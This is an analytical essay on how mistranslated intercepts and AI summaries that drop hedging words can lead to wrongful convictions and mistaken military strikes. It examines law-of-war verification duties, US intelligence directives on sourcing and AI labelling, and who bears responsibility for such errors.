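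Spain's National Court acquitted Osman in October 2007. The New York Sun's *Alleged Mastermind Acquitted in Madrid Attack* reported that, two days earlier, an Italian appeals court had upheld his conviction for his part in the same plot. The translation was one of several reasons for the acquittal. The Spanish court also objected to how the recordings had been obtained, and wrongly thought that the Italian verdict barred it from trying him for belonging to a terrorist group. But without the confession, it found too little evidence that he had instigated the bombings.

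A misheard word helped keep Angelo Massaro in an Italian prison for more than 20 years. According to The Local's *Misheard word led to 20 years' wrongful imprisonment for Italian man* (2017), police recorded him a week after a murder in 1995 telling his wife "tengo stu muert", which they took to mean "I've got this dead person". His lawyer told Blitz Quotidiano that he meant "muers", dialect for a bulky object, which he was towing behind a car. The two words are about as similar as the Arabic words for "car" and "aircraft". The court cleared him only after the lawyer also proved that Massaro was elsewhere at the time, so correcting the word alone might not have been enough.

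### A false summary in a classified case

Both of those cases depended on translations, but the prosecution of the Holy Land Foundation, an American Muslim charity accused of funding Hamas, involved an FBI summary of a 1996 call. The summary attributed crude remarks about Jews to the charity's officials, but none of the remarks appeared in the 13-page verbatim transcript, according to the Los Angeles Times' *False quotes rock terror trial*. Prosecutors could not explain the difference but said the summary did not otherwise misrepresent the conversation.

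The defence asked the judge to have ten years of intercepts declassified so that it could look for more errors. Its lawyers could read the classified originals but could not show them to their clients, who were the only people on the defence side likely to remember the calls. The judge refused, although *Judge Refuses to Declassify FBI Evidence in Muslim Charity Case* (Adams, 2007) reports that the false quotations disturbed him. He invited the lawyers to return if they found another bad summary.

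*United States of America v. Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development* (2007), a later order in the case from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, explains why the summaries mattered so much. Prosecutors had relied mainly on them to choose which calls to use as evidence, and the court advised the defence to search the same way. The defence estimated that 90% of the thousands of intercepts had never been summarized. Searching the summaries could not uncover helpful remarks in those calls, or remarks that a linguist had left out of a summary. The court was unsympathetic because the defence had gone at least 18 months without asking for any specific call to be declassified.

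### How the conditions differ from targeting

Civilian results can't simply be carried over to intercepts. Some differences make them too favourable as a guide and others make them too harsh.

| Condition | Hospitals, police and courts | Targeting | Bias in the civilian results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's knowledge | The doctor or officer was usually present | The analyst did not hear the call live | Too favourable: review catches more errors |
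| Right to object | A patient can complain and a defendant can demand the recording | The caller does not know the summary exists | Too favourable: more errors are corrected later |
| Sound and language | A clinic is quiet and often needs no translation | Phone lines are poor and callers use dialect | Too favourable: drafts start out better |
| Length | A clinical note has many details to get wrong | A summary may be two sentences long | Too harsh: each text contains more errors |
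| Public scrutiny | Lawyers and reporters can expose errors | Errors usually stay secret | Too harsh if one compares the number of known failures |
| Other evidence | A doctor may act on the note alone | Reviewers can consult other intelligence | Too harsh: one error does more damage |

The officer's presence has drawbacks as well as benefits. An officer who used force has a personal reason to prefer a draft in which the suspect reached into his waistband, and reading that draft may change what the officer remembers. An analyst has no such memory for a draft to change, but may have spent weeks building a case against Khaled and so may prefer a summary that supports it.

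Prosecutors choose intercepted calls that sound incriminating, so misunderstandings are probably more common in the calls courts hear than in wiretaps generally. Court cases would therefore be a poor guide to the average intercept but a better guide to target nominations, because analysts also pick out calls that sound suspicious.

Of the differences between these systems and military ones, the use of other evidence is the most likely to favour the military, provided that the evidence is independent and someone examines it critically. When a court convicted Massaro, an innocent man, partly on a misheard word, it also had an informant's tip-off that pointed to him (ANSA, 2017).

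## What the law of war and intelligence standards require

Angelo Massaro's lawyer could reopen his case after 20 years, but a death in an air strike cannot be undone, so the law of war requires attackers to check their targets beforehand. Its main texts do not mention machine summaries, so lawyers have to apply its general rules. American intelligence agencies also have standards for expressing doubt, citing sources and labelling AI-written material.

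### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

The papers of a Sanremo roundtable, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), divide Article 57 into seven duties. The first, to take constant care to spare civilians, covers military operations in general, so it arguably applies to how a force tests its summarizing software, long before anyone nominates a target.

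A 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, to which the United States and Israel are parties, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other states interpret "feasible" in Protocol I in nearly the same way. An officer whose troops are under fire can therefore do less checking than one planning next week's strikes.

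Under Article 50, an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Even an accurate summary calling Khaled a courier would not settle his status, because a courier could be carrying ammunition to fighters or a battery to a friend.

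Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All six are still subject to customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on hostilities are also customary, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists the ICRC's customary rules 15 to 20, including the duty to verify in rule 16, among the counterparts of the protocol's articles on precautions.

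The customary rule on doubt is less settled. For wars with armed groups, the ICRC's study of custom calls for carefully assessing whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and warns against automatically attacking anyone who seems dubious. Israel's Supreme Court took a similar view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity, and careful verification when there is doubt.

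### The American rule on doubt

The US Department of Defense changed its position on the presumption of civilian status in July 2023. Its 2015 law of war manual had asserted that customary law contained no such presumption, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the West Point law blog Articles of War. Editions before the 2023 revision warned that a presumption could increase the danger to civilians, partly because fighters might exploit it by posing as civilians.

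Under the manual's revised text, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives, as quoted in another post in the Articles of War series. The manual also has a new section on feasible ways to verify a target. The Department of Defense said in its announcement that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

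A military lawyer objected in the same Articles of War series that targeting almost always involves some doubt, and that the manual does not state how much certainty is needed to overcome the presumption. Every military practitioner the lawyer had spoken to disliked the change. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) also describes the changes as significant but confusing to implement.

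The missing threshold is a particular problem for machine summaries. "Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow" looks like information that overcomes the presumption, while the caller's actual words would barely count against him. A commander could apply the manual conscientiously and still reach the wrong conclusion because the summary removed the doubt.

### How American analysts should express doubt

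The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, sets standards for analysis in numbered directives. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), grew out of a law that drew on the commissions on the September 2001 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard. When analysts express a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of seven terms. This is the first set:

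| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

With the invented figures used earlier for the call, the chance of a delivery was about one in four, so an analyst would have to write, "It is unlikely that Khaled will make a delivery tomorrow."

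Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so a second sentence could read, "We have low confidence in this judgment because the caller was repeating what unnamed people had told him." ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, so they would have to present "Khaled is a courier" as a judgment.

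These rules improve an analyst's writing but cannot supply information the analyst never saw. An analyst who receives only the machine summary could follow Directive 203 carefully and conclude that a delivery is almost certain.

### Citing the original source

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, addresses this problem more directly. It requires analysts to cite any source a judgment depends on. The citation should refer to "the most original source" that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis, and include an identifier that lets a reader retrieve that source.

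For an analyst who doesn't know Arabic, the most original suitable source might be the translation of the call. If a translation exists, citing the machine summary instead is harder to defend. But the directive does not specifically require a link to the audio, and an agency could argue that a numbered report containing only the summary is enough.

When a military operation is urgent, analysts may issue a product without full sourcing and add the sources up to 30 days later, when the strike may be long over. Agencies must keep a record of some short-lived sources for at least a year, but only if they do not already store them systematically, and legal limits on retention take priority. This requirement therefore does not guarantee that an intercept's recording will survive.

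Directive 206 applies only to types of analytic product that the agencies designate. A machine summary or a target folder compiled by a military command may fall outside it. The Joint Chiefs' target development rules partly fill this gap by requiring sources and confidence levels in the folder, but they leave vetting optional. The Russian outlet Life.ru reported that Bloomberg examined an updated version of US targeting doctrine in June 2026 and found that it gives AI a more important role in future target selection. This second-hand account is weak evidence of the doctrine's exact wording.

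### Labels for AI-written intelligence

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closest to a rule on machine summaries. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. They must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable, and staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

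A label might have led officials to question the report on the Chinese ship sooner, though it is unclear whether Directive 505 applied to the command that issued the report. But a general label does not show which word is doubtful, and readers may well stop noticing labels if every report carries one. Federal News Network describes a separate standard from December 2024 on how to cite AI-generated reporting, but it covers public and commercial information, not intercepts.

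The legal position became less certain in June 2026. Directive 505 bases its risk-management rules on a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, which President Donald Trump rescinded, along with "associated guidance", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The labelling rule could survive, because it appears in the directive itself, which also cites statutes as its authority. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by a scientists' group, still included Directive 505 in July 2026 without marking it as rescinded.

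*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, criticises the loss of a framework that had accompanied NSM-25. The framework banned some uses of AI and required minimum safeguards for others. One ban covered intelligence reports based solely on AI output and distributed without sufficient warning to readers.

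The new memorandum holds commanders at every level accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. These obligations offer little protection to a foreigner whose call a model has misread. The White House also ordered a new AI governance policy and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by early September. CNN's report on the ship, published later that month, still described a military without a single standard for verifying AI output.

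The weapons directive may not help much. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the 2023 version does not cover the use of AI or specific ways to test it, and software that writes summaries does not fire weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, a summarizer built into such software might have to pass the same tests as a weapon.

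### The case for relying on a reviewed summary

An officer who approved an attack after reading a reviewed machine summary could defend the decision like this:

1. The summary was the best information reasonably available at the time.
2. A competent person had reviewed it.
3. Further checks were not feasible.
4. The officer weighed the remaining doubt and found too little of it to stop the attack.

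If all four statements are true, the officer has a good defence even if the dead man turns out to have been a civilian, because the lawfulness of the decision depends on the information available when the officer made it.

The first statement is open to challenge if the force still has the recording, because the recording is then available to the force even if the officer has never opened it. Staff have always condensed intelligence for commanders, who could not do their job otherwise, and nothing in Article 57 forbids summaries. But passing the reading on to staff does not reduce what the force as a whole has to check. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol calls for more information even in cases of slight doubt, and for "a serious check of its accuracy". A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal in 2000 also thought commanders had to set up an effective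 system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, though it gave them some discretion over how to use it.

The reviewer's competence depends on what he could compare with the summary. The Israeli military's rule that an Arabic-speaking officer must review translated calls would meet the requirement of competence if the officer listened to the recording. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to think that someone with only the English text could meet it.

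Some military lawyers argue that the law sets a standard of care without requiring human judgment. On that view, a program that caught more translation errors than a linguist would be an acceptable reviewer. This is a reasonable reading of Article 57, which does not specify who or what must do the verifying. But an armed force would have to show that its program performs that well on calls like Khaled's, and no public test has shown this. The ICRC has argued since 2019 that AI may support decisions on the use of force but should not replace human judgment. Both sides could accept software that checks a translation, provided a person decides on the attack.

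The fourth statement fails if the model has deleted the doubt, because an officer can't weigh a "might" that the summary left out. He could reply that he honestly had no doubt, and that the law does not expect him to guess what a summary omits. This reply would be convincing for the first such error, but less so if the force has already found that its model drops hedges, because anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt every sentence the model writes without one.

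### When the recording is one click away

Suppose the case against Khaled rests on the call, and a link in his file opens the recording. An analyst who knows the dialect can listen to the relevant passage in 20 seconds, and one who doesn't can send the call to a linguist. The check is feasible unless nobody qualified is free before the decision has to be made. Someone planning to bomb a man's house tomorrow probably has five minutes for it, though an officer trying to stop a rocket crew may not.

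A force may collect too many calls to listen to them all, but that is a poor excuse for not listening to the few behind a nomination, because the force decides how many people it nominates. At nine minutes of calls per nomination, as in the earlier estimate, two linguists could check about 100 nominations a day, or about 35 if replays and earlier calls tripled the time. A unit that wanted to nominate more people than that could postpone the rest.

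Brianna Rosen, an Oxford academic and former National Security Council official, argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* that AI has made verification much harder by speeding up targeting and enlarging the pool of targets. She warns that human review can be perfunctory even when a person formally approves each attack. The Israeli military disputes reporting she relies on, but her argument about speed applies to any force that adds software without adding reviewers.

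Speed has military value because a target may move, and a linguist rechecking old calls cannot listen for warnings of a new attack. Directive 203 also requires analysts to be timely, and The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* cites the intelligence scholar Sherman Kent's view that late analysis is useless. A commander may weigh these reasons when deciding whether to skip a check on a particular target, but they do not justify a routine of never listening to the calls. If the number of targets alone were an excuse, a force could reduce its legal duty by buying software that proposed more of them.

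Listening to the recording is not always necessary. If clear video shows Khaled launching rockets, the call about "the thing" adds little, and the linguist's time is better spent on another case. Listening matters when the nomination would be noticeably weaker without the call. On this reading, an officer who relies on such a call to plan an attack should have someone listen to it if the recording and a linguist are available. The treaty does not explicitly require this, and some military lawyers would leave more to the commander's discretion.

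Better software also makes more checks feasible. In the past, nobody could reasonably have blamed an analyst for missing one call about a car battery among thousands. If a program now needs only a few seconds to search every stored call that mentions Khaled, it is harder to excuse not running the search.

### Who is responsible for the error

Suppose a model drops the "might", and five people then act in good faith: an analyst nominates Khaled, a reviewer passes the file, a lawyer agrees that the force may attack a courier, a commander orders the strike, and a pilot kills Khaled, who was carrying a car battery.

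Probably none of the people involved has committed a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, which an honest mistake about who someone is usually rules out. The Yugoslavia tribunal went further in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić and included recklessness, though not mere negligence. By that standard, an officer who knew that the summaries often turned rumours into facts, and used them unchecked anyway, could be criminally liable. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but only if a subordinate committed one.

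When no one is prosecuted for a mistaken strike, accountability may be limited to internal discipline and compensation. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had confused the building with a Yugoslav military procurement office. The committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal found that the aircrew were not to blame for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to pursue senior leaders, because another agency had misinformed them. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid China for the casualties and the damage.

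A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual. But it breaks the law only if it fails in a duty, such as the duty to verify. In Khaled's case, the signals unit may have had the recording, the engineers may have known that the model dropped hedges, and the command may have known that nobody listened to the calls. No single person knew all three facts, but the force as a whole could have prevented the error, which is arguably enough to put the state in breach.

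Disciplinary rules can apply to people who were merely careless. American military law, for example, allows punishment for negligently failing to perform a duty. It then matters what each person could have checked. The analyst could perhaps have opened the translation, while the pilot had no access to the call. ODNI holds staff responsible for conclusions they draw with AI, but this is fair only if they have the means to find the AI's mistakes.

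Officials made some of the most important decisions months before the strike, when they chose the model, tested it, wrote its instructions and decided how long to keep recordings. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, recommend oversight throughout a system's life, along with human control and limits on its design. Such oversight would give investigators a record of who accepted a known weakness and why.

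An officer who knows the model has made an error will also find it harder to claim good faith if it happens again. Directive 505 requires agencies to have a process for responding to inaccurate AI output. If an officer received a report that the model had changed "might" to "will", and then approved another target from an unchecked summary, he could no longer claim that the error surprised him.
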